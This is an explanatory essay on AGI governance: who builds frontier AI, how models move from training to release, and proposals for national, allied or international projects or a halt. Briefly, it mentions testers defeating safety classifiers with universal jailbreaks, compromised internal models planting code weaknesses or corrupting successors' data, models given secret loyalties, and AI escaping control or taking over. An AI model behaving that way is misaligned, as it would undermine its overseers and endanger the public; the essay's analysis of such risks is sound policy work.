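# How many developers will build AGI, and who decides whether powerful AI is deployed

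## The two questions, and who builds frontier AI today

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, are working towards it. Governments, investors and researchers disagree about who should be allowed to build it, and they often conflate two questions: how many developers will build AGI, and who decides whether and how anyone uses it.

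The two questions have different answers in medicine. Hundreds of companies develop drugs, but in the United States a single agency, the Food and Drug Administration, can keep any of those drugs off the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) compares AI with drug development, where companies must send the agency their trial protocols and results before and during testing. If a single company built AGI and used it internally, no outside body would decide whether it could be deployed. Reducing the number of builders does not by itself create an outside check, which a government can set up however many builders there are.

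### Terms

The definition of AGI above is a working one. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a report by more than 100 independent experts, defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities. A system could meet that second definition and still fall short of specialists in their own fields. People who disagree about how many companies will have AGI may therefore mean different systems.

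Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ten thousand times that of GPT-2. The EU's AI Act and other rules tie extra scrutiny to training compute because developers can count the operations in advance, but often learn what a model can do only after training it.

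Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its network. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the best capability of the day. The definition used by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips and money behind AI, covers both the companies with the most computing power and those that have less but compete on capability, such as the leading Chinese laboratories (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026).

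An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people not involved in it. If criminals use a company's model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss, rather than the company. Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to move faster and spend less on safety than each would choose without competition. A company that delays a model three months for extra testing bears the whole cost of the delay and may lose customers to a competitor, while most of the benefit of the testing goes to others.

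### From training to release

A model passes through several stages before the public sees it, and different people can stop it at each.

Developers first train the model, starting by collecting and cleaning data. They then run pre-training, the most expensive step, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model for particular uses, alternating between adjusting it and testing it. The company's management can halt the work at any point, and chip suppliers can in effect do the same by refusing to sell or rent chips. Belfield sets out how governments could take a larger part, with companies at first only notifying the government of a planned frontier run, later submitting a risk assessment, and eventually needing a regulator's approval. Approval before training is still only a proposal, but companies already need a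 regulator's approval for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

Internal use comes next, and outsiders see the least of it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) defines an internally deployed model as one that does AI research, writes training data, evaluates other models, or maintains the systems on which the company builds and runs its AI. A model can count even if the public also has access to it. A faulty or compromised model doing this work could plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of its successors. Such use is already routine. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding model, to monitor and debug the training of later Codex releases, and Anthropic estimated that its Mythos Preview model gave its staff an average fourfold productivity gain.

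At this stage the company holds almost all the power to stop a model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies that build them, and found that this use was apparently ungoverned. Lawmakers have since filled part of the gap. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they have used a model, including to build and test other models. Charnock and colleagues object that neither text specifies what information about internal use a developer must disclose. Neither text requires a developer to get permission before using a new model to help build the next one.

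Many developers next give access to selected partners, such as private customers or outside testers. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests and answers. The testers found ways around them, including universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on all kinds of requests, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. David Rein of METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. These testers influenced the safeguards, but they worked by invitation, and finding a flaw gave them no authority to hold a model back.

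A public product reaches users through an app, or through an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can restrict, change or withdraw the model. A government can also intervene, as the United States did for the first time with its order against Anthropic in June 2026. Belfield proposes a more regular check, a release gate at which regulators would review independent test results and decide whether to authorise a potentially high-risk model. They could demand more tests or further training first. Outsiders can, however, train a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers, a method called distillation, and they keep what they have learned even if the stronger model is withdrawn.

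For some models, the developer also posts the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the model after that, so whoever approves the upload is the last person with real power to stop it. Users can remove its safeguards more easily than they could through a company's interface, and can run it where no one is monitoring. A government may still punish the developer or order websites to take the file down, but existing copies will keep working.

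### The present developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead frontier AI development, followed by Meta, SpaceX and the leading Chinese laboratories. The table gives the computing capacity of the five American developers at the end of 2025, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the main source of each one's chips. Capacity is measured in H100s, an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI converts every other chip into H100s by the number of operations it can perform.

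| Developer | Capacity in thousands of H100 equivalents (90% interval) | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 (1,251–2,185) | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 (1,008–2,549) | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190 (842–1,717) | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 (606–1,638) | Its parent, Meta, with some rented capacity |
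| SpaceXAI | 615 (551–700) | Its parent, SpaceX |

The intervals are wide, especially for Google DeepMind and Meta, because Google and Meta do not disclose how they divide their chips between their AI laboratories, their other products and, in Google's case, its cloud customers. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind could easily be an estimation error. The ranking also does not measure the quality of the models. Anthropic had roughly two thirds of OpenAI's computing capacity but competes with it for the best model.

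AI developers depend on others for chips, cloud services and capital. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, was Epoch AI's one example of a specialist AI company that owned most of its hardware, and SpaceX has since acquired it. Some suppliers are also competitors. Google rents chips to Anthropic while building rival models, and SpaceX has begun to rent capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Further up the supply chain, Belfield counts only one to three companies at many of the steps that lead to an advanced chip, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear export rules cover.

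A cloud company or a chip maker could therefore slow a frontier developer without the help of any law. However, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five developers in the table together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15%. The rest is already used for other things, but a newcomer with enough money could bid for it.

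Building frontier AI is very expensive. OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Google and Meta can fund their AI labs from their other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to get the money from customers and investors.

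The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). Epoch AI counts the leading Chinese laboratories as frontier developers but has not yet estimated their computing power. American export controls limit their access to advanced chips. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. The Chinese developers release many of their models with open weights, and these trail the best closed models by some months.

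### How the worry began

The fear that one party would control AGI is older than any of these models. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought the London laboratory DeepMind the year before. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails that came out through litigation. OpenAI started that December as a nonprofit, and Altman's plan for it addressed both questions. It would be a second builder, and its bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk wrote in February 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world"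 philosophy. In September 2017 two of OpenAI's founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, raised the same fear about Musk. The founders needed billions of dollars for chips and were negotiating over a for-profit company, and the two told Musk that the proposed terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had written a week earlier that he would control the company at first but that this would "change quickly" as the board grew. He left in February 2018 and later sued. OpenAI (2024) published the 2017 exchange in its own defence, so only one side selected the emails. *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the court dismissed the suit in May 2026 because Musk had filed it too late, and that Musk said he would appeal.

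### Four views, and where they part

OpenAI's founders hoped that more builders would mean more safety. In 2016, Brockman drafted an answer for a journalist saying that many AI agents of about equal capability could keep any one bad actor in check. Sutskever had already argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware, so the laboratory should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, later took that worry further and described a world in which very many people can build unsafe AGI before anyone has built a safe one. Small teams were reproducing the large laboratories' results with far fewer resources, and Bergal doubted that the laboratories could keep their software secret from a determined thief.

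People who weigh these dangers differently have arrived at four views of who should build AGI:

- One government, usually that of the United States, should lead a single project and bar or absorb the others.
- Countries should build AGI together, or agree that nobody builds it for now.
- A few companies should go on building it under government supervision, with regulators able to refuse a training run or a release.
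- Many developers should build it, so that no company or state can dominate the rest.

The views can overlap in practice. Belfield, for example, would begin with national regulation of companies, add an international agency modeled on the nuclear inspectorate, and consider a joint project of the United States and its allies.

Their supporters disagree about facts as much as values. They disagree about how many developers will be able to afford or copy AGI, and whether an early lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. They also disagree about who really decides on a release when a company and a government want different things, and why investors and boards fund a technology that its makers call dangerous. Some compare AI to the fossil fuel industry, which profited while other people bore much of the damage, but others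 think this comparison is misleading.

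## The case for a single project led by one government

Supporters of a single project usually argue from national security. They expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, which they expect to change the military balance as nuclear weapons did. Most of them want the United States to build it. The best-known version of the argument is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and that the leading laboratories would more or less voluntarily merge into it. "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise," he wrote. He has a financial interest in the field, as he had recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to his biography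 for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024).

### The reasons for one project

Aschenbrenner argues that a chief executive with sole command of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government. Democracies put their armies under elected leaders, and the laws, courts and habits that restrain those leaders have lasted for centuries. The special governance structures of AI laboratories, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. This is a good argument for public authority over the use of superintelligence, but it does not settle how many companies should build it, since the US government commands its air force while several companies compete to supply the aircraft.

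The security argument is that companies cannot protect their models from foreign spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes all the frontier laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents or access inside them. Belfield uses a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, on which only levels four and five would protect a model's weights from a determined state. In 2024 no AI company had reached level three, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. At the highest levels, employees would work in windowless rooms without personal phones, and investigators would examine their finances and foreign relatives. A company that did this alone would lose staff to its rivals and fall behind them, so Belfield expects companies to do it only if the government requires all of them to and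 helps them.

One project could also take time over a safety problem without losing ground to Western rivals. Aschenbrenner doubts that ordinary regulation could give several companies the same freedom, because he expects AI to start improving itself so fast that the situation changes every week. Someone might have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months over ambiguous safety measurements, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights. He is confident that a government would handle this better than start-ups would, but not that it would handle it well.

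Finally, a merged project could pool the West's chips. The central estimates for the five American developers in the table above add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, 3.5 times OpenAI's capacity. That is a large gain, but it would come only once. The power draw of OpenAI's fleet grew more than ninefold in the two years to the end of 2025, or more than threefold a year, so a merger would increase the capacity available to OpenAI's researchers by roughly as much as another year of growth at that rate.

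The idea gained official backing in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, made a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI its top recommendation. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. The commission proposed that Congress let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and that the defense secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

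Neither measure would merge the companies or close any of them. The commission used the name "Manhattan Project" for a programme of public money and priority orders that several competing companies could share. Such a programme would speed up the race with China without easing competition between companies at home. When Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February, neither Congress nor the Trump administration planned to regulate AI much.

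### Centralising without nationalising

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, uses "centralising" in a stricter sense, to mean merging all existing AGI projects into one or shutting down all but the leader. The government would have to be closely involved but would not have to own the resulting project.

Outright nationalisation looks unlikely. Belfield points out that buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and taking them for less would bring long legal and political fights. AI companies also pay many of their staff partly in shares, so taking the companies below market price would anger the people the project most needed. Aschenbrenner expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the laboratories, the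 cloud companies and the government.

The government might not need the companies' consent. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires, and control the distribution of scarce materials, services and facilities. A president could use it to send most of the advanced chips to one project. Other developers would remain legal and private but could no longer train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether the Act permits this, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. Belfield suggests a gentler version, in which chip makers sell their newest chips to the project first, and the project passes them on to licensed companies once it has trained a frontier model on them.

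### The Manhattan Project as a precedent

The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, shows that a government can organise scientists and industry on a huge scale once it decides to. The full effort began in December 1941, more than two years after Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt. In the meantime, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and in 1941 an American committee ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be just as late and clumsy with AI.

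The Manhattan Project is weak evidence on whether merging rivals speeds up their work, because there was almost nothing to merge. A reader who replied to Hadshar and Davidson pointed out that hardly any Western group was working on a bomb beforehand, whereas AI already has several well-funded developers. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of American GDP in their peak years. That would be about $100 billion today, roughly the yearly investment committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture. Since investment is already on that scale, a government project would mainly add authority rather than money.

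The same reader offered nuclear fusion as a closer parallel, arguing that many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s, but that progress slowed sharply after funders put most of their money into one reactor design. Another reader replied that fusion had stalled for lack of better magnets and electronics, and that funders probably centralised because the problem was hard. Both explanations fit the history, so fusion is weak evidence for either side.

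Secrecy is the most worrying part of the Manhattan Project precedent. Belfield recounts that the administration hid the project's funding from the Cabinet, the vice president and Congress, and that the public never debated whether to build or use the bomb. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, still infiltrated the project. Aschenbrenner would involve Congress this time and have the Senate confirm the project's senior officials. He also hopes for a coalition like the one in the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the bomb on anyone without each other's consent. But Belfield notes that the United States kept Britain and Canada out of the decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

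### A partnership with allies

Belfield's own proposal would give allies a more secure role. The US government, allied democracies and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, OpenAI and Anthropic would build frontier AI together. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme, which Lockheed Martin leads and allied countries join at one of three tiers. Countries that pay more receive more technology, can bid for more of the work and get the aircraft sooner.

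The allies would share a bill that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. They would also bring things the United States lacks, such as Dutch chipmaking equipment, Taiwanese factories, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. The US government would make the decisions, but allies and companies could object, and could leave if they thought the project reckless. Belfield thinks their involvement would also reassure China, because an American president could not easily hide plans for a surprise attack from so many partners.

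The partnership would begin with a pilot in which its members ordered the next generation of chips in advance and trained one frontier model. If that went well, they would buy each later generation, and the remaining private and national projects would join because the partnership had first access to the best chips. Eventually it could allow rival states to inspect it, as in arms control treaties.

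Belfield ranks three kinds of project on seven qualities:

| Qualities | Best | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and safety | US-led allies | One nation | Private companies |
| Security against theft | One nation | US-led allies | Private companies |
| Avoiding rivalry, keeping the peace and resisting misuse | US-led allies | Private companies | One nation |
| Feasibility | Private companies | One nation | US-led allies |

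These rankings are one researcher's judgments, and they do not show how far apart the options are. Even so, Belfield, who supports centralisation, ranks a purely national project below private companies on three of the seven criteria, because a government could use the AI against its own democracy, and other states, fearing for their security, might race or threaten conflict. The allied version ranks last on feasibility, and the F-35 itself is notorious for delays and overspending. Belfield also accepts that going from perhaps four frontier projects to one would mean more bureaucracy and fewer approaches to building AI.

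### One Western project compared with several

Hadshar and Davidson ask how having one AGI project in the West instead of several would affect racing, the concentration of power and information security. By "the West" they mostly mean the United States.

A merger would reduce racing between developers in the same country, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition also encourages companies to look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer.

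A merger's effect on the race with China depends on the size of the American lead. Suppose American companies would reach human-level AI in 36 months and China in 42. The United States could then spend up to six months on safety before China caught up. If a merger brought the American date forward to 30 months and China's date stayed the same, the United States would have a year. It could use the extra time to slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Hadshar and Davidson think a pause would be most valuable.

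However, China might respond by merging its own laboratories, possibly faster than the United States had, because an American national project would signal that the US government saw AGI as a contest for power. If that saved China six months as well, the American lead would shrink back to six months and both countries would have less time to prepare. The best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones, so even a modest Chinese response could cancel the gain. China might also try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the most advanced chips. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the American project. And if politicians had presented the project to voters as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause even with a long lead.

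It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one company, and few outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. With no competitor to take its customers, it would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Hadshar and Davidson fear that, at worst, a small group could use the project to seize permanent power. The group could keep the strongest models for itself, or give them secret loyalties, meaning a hidden disposition to serve particular people.

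Good rules could reduce this danger. The project could let many companies adapt and resell its models, and Congress could forbid it to lobby or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would be as reliable as competition, because a company has to please its customers to survive, while a government can change a rule. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no side on whether to centralise, proposes a board of technical experts with legal power to block the training of new models. Staff could also trigger an emergency pause and send urgent warnings directly to the country's leaders, through a channel like the one the US government set up in 1959 for critical intelligence. In its first year, that system cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. These measures would help most against accidents, because a board can restrain a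 president who wants to misuse the project only if that president obeys the law.

A single project could improve information security or weaken it. It would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But spies also get in through people and buildings, and a very large project might have more of both than the companies it replaced. It would also be a more tempting target, and China would have more reason to attack it early, before its defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would probably do more to keep model weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive.

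### The verdict and the replies to it

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate so much power. They call their note rough and hold this view with little confidence. They are surer that nobody should be certain of the opposite: "If you are very confident that centralizing would be good — you shouldn't be." They think the difference between a well-run and a badly run project matters more than the number of projects, and they list several findings that could change their minds:

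- Only a single project could be secure enough.
- Regulation could not restrain racing between Western companies.
- China could not speed up as much as the United States, perhaps for lack of chips.
- Someone found a reliable way for a single project to share its AI and guard against a coup.
- The risk of an AI takeover, or of very destructive weapons spreading, outweighed the risk from concentrated power.
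- A good single project was within reach, or the realistic alternatives with several projects were bad.
- Centralisation was inevitable, which they doubt, because rising costs and government involvement could still leave several projects standing.

Readers' strongest objections concerned the risk of an AI takeover. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below 10%, which is lower than many researchers' estimates. One reader objected that which humans hold power matters only if humans stay in control of the AI. Another compared each AGI project to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic, and argued that fewer draws are better if one bad draw can ruin everything. This argument is strongest if the projects fail independently of each other. Projects that use similar methods may share the same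 flaw, so cutting their number would help less.

Other readers thought the note was wrong about speed. One argued that centralising would slow progress massively. For people who worry most about losing control of AI, that would be a benefit, since researchers would have longer to make it safe. A slowdown would also undo the argument from the American lead, which depends on the merged project being faster. Another reader suggested comparing projects at the same level of capability instead of on the same date, because most of the risks depend on what the AI can do.

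A reader replied to Hadshar and Davidson that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, and that every extra project adds people who might leak secrets. This objection is fair if all the projects are close to the frontier, since a thief needs only one copy of the weights. Hadshar and Davidson answer that the government could hold every company to the same high security standard. If it could not, security would be the best reason to merge the projects.

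Another objection concerned who would run the project. One reader began a similar analysis but abandoned it after concluding that President Trump would probably appoint someone who did not understand the dangers. Aschenbrenner wants a government project whichever administration is in office. If several companies were developing AGI instead, one bad appointment would do less damage, though regulators also depend on political appointments.

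Hadshar and Davidson also describe a limited project that might keep some of the benefits. It would only pre-train models and test their safety. It would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would fine-tune them and sell access. The most expensive and dangerous step would happen in one place, and customers could still choose between suppliers. But the project would still decide who received its models. In one reader's version, it would also build AI agents for research, so it would keep a powerful use of AI for itself.

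### Government control without a merger

The US government took more control over AI in 2026, but it did not merge the developers. In June it forced two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*), without owning the company that developed them or building a model of its own. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, and he defined the project loosely enough that close supervision of several companies might almost count. Hadshar and Davidson had pointed out that a government could be deeply involved through defence contracts and partnerships and still leave several projects running.

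President Trump has also shown interest in part-ownership, telling reporters on 5 June that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and make Americans "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic stayed out. The administration was still exploring the idea on 22 June (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

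If a government owned shares in several competing developers, they would still be separate projects, and a small stake would give it little say over a release. Owning shares could even weaken public oversight, because a government that profits from AI sales has a reason to keep the models on the market. The USCC, the commission that called for a Manhattan Project, has kept its attention on China. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, devotes a chapter to China's bid to control AI "from wafer to weights". AI, chips and data security are the main themes of the report's 30 recommendations, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

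## The case for an international project or an agreed halt

A national project would leave one government in control of AGI. Two proposals would share that control among countries. Some people want several governments to build AGI together and forbid anyone else to build it. Others want governments to agree that nobody builds it until researchers know how to do so safely. Both proposals depend on stopping training outside the agreement, and a halt could end with a joint project.

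### A joint project modelled on Intelsat

*The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is one of the most concrete plans for an international project. It was published by Forethought, which also published Hadshar and Davidson's doubts about a single Western project. Its main idea is that other countries need real influence over only a few decisions. The United States could make the rest, which would make the project quicker to run and easier for Washington to accept.

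The model is Intelsat, which set up the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the money and technology to build the network alone, but chose to have partners to win over developing countries during the Cold War. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, which gave it 60.1% of the votes. Important decisions needed another 12.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. The satellites covered every continent by 1969. The United States had promised to renegotiate in return for a quick and favourable deal, and from 1973 the permanent agreements capped its share of the votes at 40%.

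Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, applies this design to AGI. The founders would include the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other founders would be Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are essential to making chips. China could join later, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford.

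The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the rules, whether or not they join. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would have no vote. The United States could therefore decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights and what values to give it, would need a two-thirds majority.

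MacAskill gives two versions of the two-thirds rule, and the difference could decide who controls a release. In the main proposal, a major decision needs two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders (at least six of the nine). The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%. Under the treaty's wording, it could then make every major decision alone. It could block any decision under either version.

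Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times the training compute of GPT-4. They would also have to accept oversight to check that the new model could not do much to automate AI research. They could still train large models for other purposes. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* adds that a joint project should speed up helpful abilities, such as forecasting, as well as limit dangerous ones.

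The plan also has physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches for every data centre. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill admits that the United States might refuse the kill switches. In a weaker version, each founder could destroy only its own chips.

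MacAskill tentatively supports the plan, but fears it could bring bureaucracy, poor decisions and too much concentrated power. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant since first writing it. He now thinks it more likely than before that AI improving its own software will have a fairly modest effect, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to prevent misalignment. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly, which is meant to allow time for safety work while AI progresses very fast.

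The Intelsat precedent is also weakest on renegotiation. Like Intelsat's original agreement, MacAskill's treaty would be provisional, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But AGI might make the United States strong enough to ignore its partners, which satellites did not do in 1973, so the allies' protection would depend much more on the kill switches and divided weights than on a promise to renegotiate.

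### An agreed halt

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping AI development before AI can automate AI research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. They argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. If only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they want the United States and China to lead a worldwide agreement through a joint executive council.

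The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is a thousandth of MacAskill's threshold and a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce these limits, governments would first have to find the world's AI chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored data centre. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster could exceed the limit only slowly. Inspectors would have continuing access to the larger sites, at least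 until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could detect whether a chip was training a new model or running an old one.

The agreement would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues concede is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year, and other estimates are as high as sixtyfold. At those rates, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in about two to six years, so a limit on computation alone would soon fail. Scher and colleagues would forbid work that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification, and check compliance by interviewing researchers. They think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

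American courts might object to restrictions on AI research. *Restricting dangerous research* recounts how Bernstein, with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sued the US government over its export controls on encryption, arguing that the Constitution protects computer code as speech. The government ended up unable to enforce the controls on encryption code. However, the United States has long restricted the publication of nuclear research.

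Some people who worry about AI also fear the institutions that a halt would require. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that many versions of international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a strong answer to anyone who would leave the companies alone, but a weaker one to people who would have regulators supervise several companies, since they also want to prevent so few people from controlling superintelligence.

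### How a halt could end

Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after alignment research had succeeded for years and experts agreed that its methods worked. They also suggest waiting for a cautious, globally monitored AI project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how this would work. The project could resume development while everyone else remained under the old limits. MacAskill's proposal is similar, but he would create the project first and bar its rivals, rather than stop everyone and perhaps allow a project later.

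Governments could easily check whether a joint project existed. Its existence would ease the race between developers, but it would not show that AI had become safe. Finke doubts that many governments would want to create a body that might become more powerful than any of them. If the agreement also required a particular country to join, that country could prolong the halt by staying out.

Finke recommends a five-year halt instead, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the time it took to build the fastest frontier data centre to date.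 Finke acknowledges that a known end date has a drawback, because companies that expect the limits to lapse can spend the halt preparing to race again.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, prefers a limit on AI capability that rises over time. Its *AI 2040* sets out "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains that existing companies would keep training models in data centres that both the United States and China could inspect. The two governments would set the ceiling and raise it together. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matched the best human experts, and use that AI to work on alignment before anyone built superintelligence in about 2040.

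Plan A therefore lets several companies build AI but requires the two governments to agree on how far development may go. To most people it would hardly feel like a halt. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The planners worry that a much longer delay would fail because treaties collapse, hidden chips keep running and algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, are prepared to wait for decades.

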